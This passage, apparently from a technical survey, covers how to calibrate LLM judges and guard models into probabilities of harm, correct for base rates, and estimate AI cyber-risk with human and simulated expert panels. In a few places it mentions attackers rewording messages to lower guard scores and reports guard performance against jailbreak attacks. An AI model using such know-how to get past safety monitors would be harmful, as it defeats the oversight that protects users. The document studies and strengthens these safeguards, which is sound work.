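| RewardBench | 59% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43% | 58% |

The error rate among accepted verdicts averaged just under 10% throughout. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, the two judges accepted only 2% and 7% of verdicts. The researchers left out ties, so real use may involve more cases in which neither answer is clearly better.

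Badshah and colleagues present a theorem that the error rate among accepted verdicts will not exceed the target if the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, as they would be if all were drawn at random from one pool. A new type of prompt can break this condition. Even when it holds, the limit applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so errors may be much more common on one topic than on another.

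The guarantee also cannot hold for every judge. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its uncertainty score is unrelated to its errors, any cutoff will leave 12% of accepted verdicts wrong. But there is a 28% chance that the ten labelled verdicts with the lowest uncertainty are all right, which is enough for SCOPE to find a cutoff that passes. The experiments met the target because the uncertainty scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Methods with stricter confidence bounds can limit the risk of accepting a cutoff that passes by luck, but they leave more cases to people.

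Some developers have a fixed amount of reviewing time instead of a target error rate, so they need to find as many errors as possible in the few answers they can review. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared a probe with the probability of "YES" when three open models judged their own mathematics solutions. Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest probe scores found more of the errors than reviewing the 5% with the lowest "YES" probabilities in all six combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. In one combination, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors even though AUROC showed no clear difference between the two scores. AUROC averages performance over every possible amount of reviewing, so it can miss an advantage at 5%. The probe's AUROC fell when it was transferred to the other dataset, although some model settings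 also changed.

The cases a judge is least sure about are not always the ones where review helps most. Landesberg tested this on 500 prompts with four candidate answers each, using reference scores to replace the judge's choice on a quarter of the prompts. Picking the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest achieved only 5% of the possible gain over picking prompts at random. Picking those where the judge gave the widest 95% intervals for its scores achieved 26%, even though those intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

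## Turning a model's harm score into a probability of harm

Platforms and AI developers screen messages with guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. A guard model's token probability for "unsafe" only measures how strongly the model favors that label, but recalibration can turn it into a probability of harm if people can label enough cases. The recalibrated score estimates the probability of whatever event the labels record, and it depends on how common that event is among the messages the model screens.

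### What counts as harm

A harm score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that a message breaks a written policy, that most raters would call it harmful, or that it leads to someone getting hurt. A calibration map fitted to one of these events will usually give wrong probabilities for the others. Most raters may consider a news report harmful because it quotes a racist slur, even if the policy exempts journalism. A threat may break a policy even if the sender never acts on it.

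Raters also disagree with one another. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that at least three of five paid raters had classed as cyberbullying. Among the 9,553 comments with a single most common severity grade (mild, moderate or severe), all five raters agreed on the grade for only 4.1%. Another 1,757 comments had no single most common grade, so disagreement in the full set was even greater.

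Suppose three raters grade a comment as moderate and two grade it as severe. The probability of "severe" depends on whose grade the model is meant to predict.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| These five raters' majority grade is "severe" | 0% |
| Five new raters' majority grade is "severe" | about 32% |
| One new rater's grade is "severe" | about 40% |
| The comment causes its target lasting distress | unknown |

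The two middle figures assume that 40% of all raters would choose "severe" and the rest "moderate", a rough guess based on five answers.

A calibration check can penalize a model for predicting this disagreement correctly. Suppose 60% of raters grade each of 100 comments "moderate" and 40% grade it "severe". A model that gives those same probabilities matches the raters exactly. But the check compares only the model's top grade, "moderate", with the majority grade. The two agree every time, so the model has 60% confidence and 100% accuracy, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40. A model that gave "moderate" a probability of 100% would have an ECE of zero.

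Bisharat and colleagues therefore compared the models' probabilities with the share of raters who chose each label. In datasets covering severity, abuse and irony, recalibrating an existing model to those shares gave most of the benefit of retraining it on them. In the irony data, predicting the shares improved the match with both men's and women's judgments but did not narrow the gap between the two groups. The model gives each text one set of probabilities, which cannot fit both groups when they disagree.

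The cutoff for a label matters too. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish guard model trained to predict the percentage of annotators who put a text in a category such as hate or self-harm. In the evaluation, a text belongs to a category only if at least 60% of annotators put it there. If 55% of annotators call a text hateful and the model correctly predicts 55%, the model flags the text because its threshold is 50%, and this counts as a false alarm in the evaluation.

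Other labels describe danger rather than harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which an AI's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. GPT-4o labeled the conversations, and the researchers removed those it rated ambiguous. A perfectly calibrated probe would therefore give the probability that GPT-4o would call a conversation high-stakes. Most conversations about medicine are high-stakes in this sense but harm no one.

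### Calibrated confidence and missed harm

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven benchmarks into one test with about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The benchmarks define harm differently. One counts any description of an immoral action, another counts any exchange that falls into one of 14 harm categories, and a third counts statements about social groups that people rated at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. Hu left out the statements rated 3.

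Six general-purpose open models chose whether to flag each item, and Hu used the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. All six were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.126 and 0.368. Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after |
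|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no decisions, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

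OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. (Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision.) Even a perfectly calibrated model can miss that many. About 82% of the items that OLMo flagged were harmful, as were about 37% of those it did not flag. If OLMo had assigned each group's exact rate to every item in that group, it would have been perfectly calibrated but would still have missed the same harmful items, because 37% is below the 50% threshold.

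A developer who finds this unacceptable can lower the threshold, but that works well only if the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones. OLMo's confidence also did not predict its errors well. Its error rate was 32% on all items and still 25% on the half it was most confident about. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 14% on all items to 4% on the more confident half.

Hu's expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from confidence in the verdict, so it can fail to reveal large errors in the probability of harm. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Platt scaling may correct such a strong tendency to flag items as harmful, which temperature scaling cannot do.

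The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for every model, but they were less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. The same was true for some of the judges in the previous section.

The results also depended on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error switched between misses and false alarms in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On the moral-judgment benchmark, the share of immoral actions that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

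Hu compared the general models with four guard models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgments because guard models aren't built for them. The guards gave false alarms on 4% to 19% of harmless items, and their ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178. The general models averaged a false alarm rate of 33% and an ECE of 0.205. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Two of the guards had also trained on data that overlapped with the test.

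Most of these models date from 2024. A newer one, GPT-5.4 mini, missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones, but OpenAI does not reveal its token probabilities, so Hu could not calculate a comparable ECE.

### Using a map on different data

Guard models had similar problems in an earlier audit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying answers.

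Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' test than in Hu's. They fitted each guard's temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The best prompt classifier's average ECE fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the best answer classifier's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of benchmarks, which is an easier problem. Like the judges in the previous section, guards need some labelled cases from the task they will be used on.

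Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the answers. Under attacks designed to get harmful answers, the first version of Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because the researchers had to divide one dataset among ten models.

Liu and colleagues also found evidence that a guard's harm score for an answer sometimes partly measures the harmfulness of the prompt. They replaced answers with a blank space and asked three versions of Llama Guard whether the answer was safe. The third version gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a harmless prompt and 16% after a harmful one. A blank answer cannot be harmful, so the difference came from the prompt. A map fitted to such scores may fail once the model being screened starts refusing more harmful requests, because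 the guard may still give the refusals high harm scores.

Rewording a text can change its harm score even when the meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports large changes, especially in small guard models, and reports that training guard models to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

### ProbGuard's forecasts of unsafe answers

A guard that checks an answer while a model is still writing it has to forecast how the answer will end. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk as the share of possible continuations that would be unsafe. It estimates this share by stopping a model after its first few tokens, sampling 16 completions of the answer, and having a judge model label each one. If the judge labels 4 of the 16 unsafe, the estimated risk is 25%.

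Sampling 16 continuations of every answer would take too much computation in normal use, so the researchers trained a guard to predict the share directly. The guard receives the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far. They trained it on the log score, averaged over the sampled outcomes.

ProbGuard was tested on three models and three sets of prompts, using the first ten tokens of each answer. For Qwen3-8B on one set, it had a Brier score of 0.014 and an ECE of 0.025, while the best of 13 alternatives scored 0.115 and 0.098. These Brier scores are not comparable with most others, because they measure the squared distance from the estimated share of unsafe continuations instead of from a single outcome. If half of the continuations are unsafe, a forecast of 50% scores 0 against that share but 0.25 against any one of them.

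The comparison also favored ProbGuard because it had been trained to predict this judge's labels, while the alternatives used other definitions of "unsafe", often meant for finished text. A version of ProbGuard that received only the tokens the model had chosen, without the probabilities of other tokens, had a Brier score of 0.016. ProbGuard's lead therefore seems to come mostly from its training target and only a little from those probabilities.

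The judge's accuracy limits the accuracy of ProbGuard's estimates. On one dataset, the judge flagged 94.4% of the unsafe answers and 5.8% of the safe ones. If those rates apply to the continuations, an opening that never leads to an unsafe answer will get an average estimate of 5.8%, and one that leads to an unsafe answer 10% of the time will get 14.7%. Using only 16 samples also adds noise. The resulting estimates typically differed by about 7 percentage points from those based on 128 samples, and they changed the final safe-or-unsafe decision in 3.6% of cases.

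ProbGuard therefore cannot estimate small risks, but it may still be useful for stopping answers that are very likely to turn out to be harmful. When applied ten tokens into an answer, it reduced the average success rate of six types of attack on Qwen3-8B from 54% to 0.8% on one set of prompts. All of those prompts were harmful, so the experiment does not show how often ProbGuard would interrupt a harmless answer.

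### Scores from comparisons

Instead of scoring messages one at a time, a judge can compare two of them and say which is more harmful. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such comparisons into one score per message. If two messages have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that the judge picks message i as the more harmful is

1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

A program chooses the scores that best fit the judge's choices. If message A has a score of 0 and message B has a score of 2, the judge should pick B as the more harmful message about 88% of the time. This does not mean that B has an 88% chance of being harmful. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted choices. A set of mild jokes could therefore get the same scores as a set of death threats.

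To get probabilities of harm, a developer needs anchor items, which are messages with known rates of harm that the judge compares with the rest. Suppose that 2% of the anchor items with scores near 0 are harmful, and 50% of those near 3. Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of harm are *as* + *b* for a message with score *s*. The log-odds are −3.892 at 2% and 0 at 50%, so

*b* = −3.892 and *a* = 3.892/3 = 1.297.

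For message B, the log-odds are 1.297 × 2 − 3.892 = −1.298, which gives a 21% chance of harm.

| Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 79% |

A straight line always fits two groups of anchors perfectly, so the developer needs at least a third group to check the line. If 40% of the anchors near 2 turned out to be harmful, the line would be wrong, and isotonic regression might work better. The anchors' labels also determine what the probability refers to. If policy experts labelled the anchors, the map gives the probability of a policy violation.

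*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) anchored combinations of verdicts in a similar way. Three guard models could produce 12 patterns of agreement and disagreement about a request or an answer. On labelled data, the share of requests that were unsafe was 2.7%, 21.1%, 55.8%, 84.7% and 96.5% across five rising levels of concern. For answers, the shares were 6.6%, 29.8%, 48.5%, 76.9% and 96.6%, so requests and answers need separate mappings from level of concern to probability.

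Each judge also needs its own map from scores to probabilities. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that judges can differ in how strongly their choices respond to the same difference between texts. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model therefore divides the difference in scores by a number fitted to each judge. With only one judge, that number can't be separated from the scale of the scores, because doubling both gives the same predictions.

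The model can also fail to fit a judge's choices. Qian and colleagues averaged each judge's answers over both orders, as SCOPE does, but a judge may still rate A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They had eight open language models compare summaries, then combined the comparisons into scores. The rank correlation between these scores and human ratings was 0.494 with the standard model and 0.505 with the judge-specific version. They did not test judgments of harm.

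*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparisons are less sensitive than direct scores to a judge's shifting use of a scale. But direct scores can work just as well. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as negativity. The ratings bunched around a few numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8. Direct scoring generally ranked the texts at least as well as comparisons did after the researchers averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, and added five examples to the prompt.

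A model can rank items well but still give them inaccurate scores. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B ranked the advertisements about equally well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with human scores. But Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice Qwen's 0.13. Isotonic regression can correct such errors if there are enough anchors.

### Correcting for the base rate

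Test sets for harm often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but on a real platform perhaps one message in 1,000 is harmful. Probabilities calibrated on the test set will therefore be far too high on the platform.

Suppose a map correctly gives messages with a certain score a 90% chance of harm on a balanced test set. Harmful messages must then be nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. For example, 9% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones might get it. If a million messages on the platform include 1,000 harmful ones, then at those rates 90 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones get the score. The probability that a message with that score is harmful is therefore 90/10,080, or about 0.9%.

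In general,

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm on the platform/odds of harm in the test set).

Here, the old odds are 9, the odds of harm in the test set are 1, and the odds of harm on the platform are 1/999. The new odds are 9/999, which again give a probability of about 0.9%. The table shows the corrected probabilities for other scores and base rates.

| Probability on balanced data | 10% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
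|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction adds the same constant to every message's log-odds, which preserves the ranking but changes which messages are worth flagging. Hu found that OLMo made the fewest errors of the six general models when at most 5% of the content was harmful and both types of error counted equally. But at a base rate of 5%, OLMo would be wrong about 12% of the time, while a system that flagged nothing would be wrong 5% of the time. After the correction, a message at this base rate is more likely harmful than not only if its balanced-data probability is above 95%.

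The same arithmetic applies to detectors that only raise an alarm. The best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues found 43% of the high-stakes conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct. The researchers suggest using such probes as a low-compute filter that passes cases on to a model that needs more compute.

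In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked the correction against real events. Their detector searched stock-index futures prices for the effects of economic announcements, whose dates they knew. On two sets of dates when announcements were common, an average of 95.5% of its detections were real. On a third set, where only 10.5% of the periods searched contained an announcement, 18.3% were real. The formula predicted 17.7%, but it used the detector's hit rate on the third set, which a user would not normally know. With the 90% hit rate from one of the other sets, it would have predicted about 23%, which is still far closer to 18.3% than 95.5% is.

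### Finding the base rate

If nobody knows the base rate on the platform, people can label a random sample of its messages. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes how to use such a sample for medical predictions. The evaluator adds the same constant to the predicted log-odds of every case in the sample, choosing the constant that makes the average predicted probability equal the observed share of events.

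For rare harms, a small sample leaves the base rate very uncertain. If 5 of 5,000 random messages are harmful, the estimated base rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 0.23%. The 90% probability from balanced data could then become anything from 0.3% to 2.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* combines a week of data, among other methods, to narrow the wide daily intervals for rare violations.

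*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results for a range of plausible base rates. In one of its examples, a defence stops 90% of attempted deceptions and lets 99.9% of legitimate interactions through. At a base rate of 0.1%, 47% of its interventions are correct. Checking only high-value moments, such as large payments, may raise the base rate and therefore the share of correct interventions.

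Base rates also differ between types of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimated exposure to each type by multiplying the share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Models refused requests for sexual content and violent extremism at similar rates on the benchmark, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times as high because users requested it more often. Using the same base rate for all harms would therefore make the probabilities too high for some types and too low for others.

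### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that harmful messages on the platform get the same mix of scores as harmful messages in the test set, and likewise for harmless messages. Only the proportions of the two groups may differ. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) relies on this assumption to estimate how detectors would perform when attacks are rare.

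The assumption often fails for harmless messages. Some benchmarks include many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, but ordinary messages rarely sound like that. If only 0.1% of harmless messages on the platform get the score in the earlier example, instead of 1%, the probability of harm is 8.3%, not 0.9%. Other test sets leave out borderline items, so harmless messages on the platform may get high scores more often than the test set suggests. If 2% of them get the score in the example, the probability falls to about 0.4%.

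*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an example from guardrails for AI agents. The researchers set a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, because zero false alarms in 192 replies would normally rule out a false-alarm rate above about 1.6%.

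The scores of harmful messages can also change, because people who want to get around a guard will keep rewording their messages until the scores fall. If only 1% of harmful messages then get the score that 9% used to get, the probability of harm at that score drops from 0.9% to 0.1%. Meanwhile, messages with low scores become more likely to be harmful than the map indicates.

A developer can check for these problems by labelling messages from the platform that received similar scores. If the corrected probability is 0.9%, a random sample of 1,000 such messages should contain about nine harmful ones. If it contains 80, the developer should refit the map on labelled messages from the platform, because a different base rate could explain the result only if harm were about ten times as common overall as the developer had assumed.

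## Estimating harms whose frequency cannot be observed

Recalibrating a guard model requires labelled cases, and some questions about harm will never have any. A developer may want to know how likely a new model is to help criminals shut down a power grid. If nobody has carried out such an attack, there is no frequency to compare the answer with. A forecast about 2100 will be resolved too late to guide anyone alive today. Other questions depend on a scenario that may never arise, such as attackers having unrestricted access to a model that can solve a certain hacking task. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) points out that even a real attack would not establish the underlying success rate.

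Human extinction is an extreme case because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. A forecaster who reports probability p can therefore only receive the Brier penalty for a non-event, p², and minimizes it by reporting zero, whatever they believe.

Conditional forecasts can also make a life-saving policy look deadly, even when they are correct. Suppose a mild wave of a disease would kill 100,000 people and a severe one 500,000, the two are equally likely, and a mask mandate would cut deaths in either by a fifth. If governments impose mandates in 10% of mild waves and 90% of severe ones, the expected toll is 368,000 with a mandate and 140,000 without. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) therefore asks what would happen if a government imposed the mandate immediately, with all else equal. That question isolates the effect of the policy, but nobody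 can observe the same country both with and without the mandate.

### Delphi and IDEA panels

The usual substitute for outcomes is a structured panel of experts. The RAND Corporation developed one such procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and main arguments, including those of the outliers, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds continue until the estimates converge. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and one assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

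IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts first study the question and answer alone. They then discuss their reasons and answer again in private, and the facilitator combines the final answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. They usually give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.

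Neither procedure identifies which experts to trust. In 1991, the risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed scoring the experts on a panel to address this. Along with the real questions, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for test questions whose answers are known to whoever runs the panel, or soon will be. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 true answers, about one should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. Cooke's calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored.

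| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Goran | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Hana | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and can drop anyone below a chosen cutoff. The analyst then weights the remaining experts' answers to the real questions in proportion to the product. Hana, whose ranges missed the truth half the time, has almost no influence, even if her ranges are several times narrower than Farah's. With enough test questions, experts maximize their expected weight by stating their percentiles honestly.

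Weighting experts by their test performance does not always change the answer much. A 2019 study used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, and its weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to what Lorenz and Fritz got by weighting the experts equally. The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones. Ice specialists can take a test on recent measurements of the same ice sheets, but it's much harder to write test questions that resemble a first attack of a new kind.

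### Panels on AI and cybercrime

Few records link actual damage to the use of AI, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, rely on IDEA panels to estimate the parts of a calculation. For a given type of cyberattack,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Each factor is first estimated without AI, then re-estimated as if attackers had a model of a given ability. The total can be roughly checked against recorded losses. If the calculation predicts a tenfold rise in damage but recorded losses stay flat, something in it is wrong.

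*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, covered a single step. Cybersecurity experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers gave them a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

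Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread what was asked. The experts worked in two groups with the same materials. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, which is equal to a large part of the effect the panel was trying to measure.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such calculations and asked nine human experts to make estimates for one of them, on ransomware attacks against small companies. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, twice. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight calculations, so the researchers also tried simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists to imitate and asked for estimates from each.

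The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If a panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each half the true value, its estimate of expected damage will be an eighth of the true value, even if its probabilities are exactly right. In the full calculation, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

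The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks. Both panels received the same starting values, and a probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far the panels' estimates can differ. The human experts also disagreed among themselves far more about quantities than about probabilities. The comparison does not show which panel was right.

The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts also made odd errors. One gave a value that was a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the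 European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what it is.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure. Five copies of a language model each receive a persona, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, along with the same evidence. Each writes an estimate and its reasons. Another copy summarises the answers anonymously, the five revise their estimates, and a program takes the mean or median. Repeating the pilot study with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

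The real targets have no known values, so the researchers tested the panels on similar quantities whose values are known. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the hidden rate. The table shows the results for the two frontier models they tested, both since superseded, with errors in percentage points.

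| Measure | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| ECE, GPT-5.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| ECE, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average error of guessing the other agents' mean | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

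The panels clearly beat simple guesses. Memory does not explain their accuracy, because the models' errors were roughly three to four times as large when they had to give Cybench results without seeing any others.

Each simulated expert also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, but these ranges were much worse than the point estimates. The truth fell within them in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. But a risk calculation needs some measure of uncertainty, because much of the expected damage may come from unlikely cases where several factors are far above their best guesses.

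These tests used a single round of answers, without a summary or revision. They show how much the models knew about other AI agents, but not whether the Delphi rounds helped.

### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Predicting a missing benchmark score mostly requires working out where an agent ranks among the others. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the models' skill lay largely in knowing which agents were stronger. A panel estimating the success of a new type of attack has no such ranking. On CyberGym, the calibration error was largest where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel, which is the closest this test came to an unprecedented case.

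Much of the correlation on BountyBench also comes from the mix of tasks. Agents found at most 12.5% of the software flaws but repaired between 25% and 90% of those they were shown. Knowing that repairing is easier than finding would be enough to get a high correlation across all tasks combined. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

An average error of five percentage points is small when the true rate is 40%, but if the chance of a successful attack is 0.1%, the same error could make an estimate fifty times too high. The benchmarks do not measure how well the panels estimate probabilities this small, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of tiny probabilities. Benchmark tasks also stay the same while the agent works on them, whereas real attackers choose weak targets and real defenders respond.

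Comparisons with human panels come closer to the real question, but there is no correct answer to check them against. The panels gave these median estimates for the most capable model in the ransomware study.

| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker each year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
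| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two AI panels' estimates differ by a factor of 19, although their written reasons included the same obstacles to attackers. A user who ran only one panel would not have seen this disagreement. Five personas are also a poor replacement for five people. In the same study, answers from different personas on one model differed by only 0.5 percentage points after the exchange of views, while answers from the same persona on the two models still differed by 4.4.

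Exchanging answers could make an estimate worse. One question concerned the average ransom, and the briefing said that victims who paid had paid $550,000 on average and that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five Claude personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth used $550,000, as intended, and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after reading that it was an outlier. The researchers discovered the misunderstanding by reading the models' reasoning. From the numbers alone, they would have seen only that the panel was converging. They reworded the question and reran the study, which was easier than it would have been with a human panel, and every persona started close to $550,000.

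### Reciprocal scoring

Experts on a panel may also put in little effort, since nobody will ever find out who was right. Karger and colleagues propose dividing the forecasters into two teams and giving each person a larger prize the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

Under this rule, a forecaster's best report is the value she expects for the other team's median. If Ines believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance but expects the other team's median to be 1%, she should report 1%. If she also cares about being right, she will report a number between the two, and it will be closer to 1% when the prize is larger.

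Karger and colleagues argue that this problem disappears in a well-chosen group. If Ines expects the other team to consist of careful forecasters with good records, her best guess of their answer is her own best guess of the truth. Karger and colleagues give an example in which three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody would gain by switching alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the serious work, the other two must do it too to match.

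The argument holds only if serious work leads all the forecasters to the same answer. If they share a bias, reciprocal scoring rewards them for keeping it, and anyone who notices the error loses money by correcting it alone. A forecaster also loses money by using private information that the others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, since a fact that each member has a 10% chance of finding will escape a team of 50 only 0.5% of the time. They also suggest keeping team membership secret, because two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers.

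A test of the method used questions whose answers later became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by random draw. The table shows the median error, in standard deviations relative to the third group's average; lower is better.

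| Basis for prizes | Median error |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

Reciprocal scoring improved accuracy about as much as scoring against the outcome. It did slightly worse on another measure, which adds up the squared distance from the outcome of each of the five percentiles that people gave for a quantity. But that measure is a poor guide to honest ranges, because a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times.

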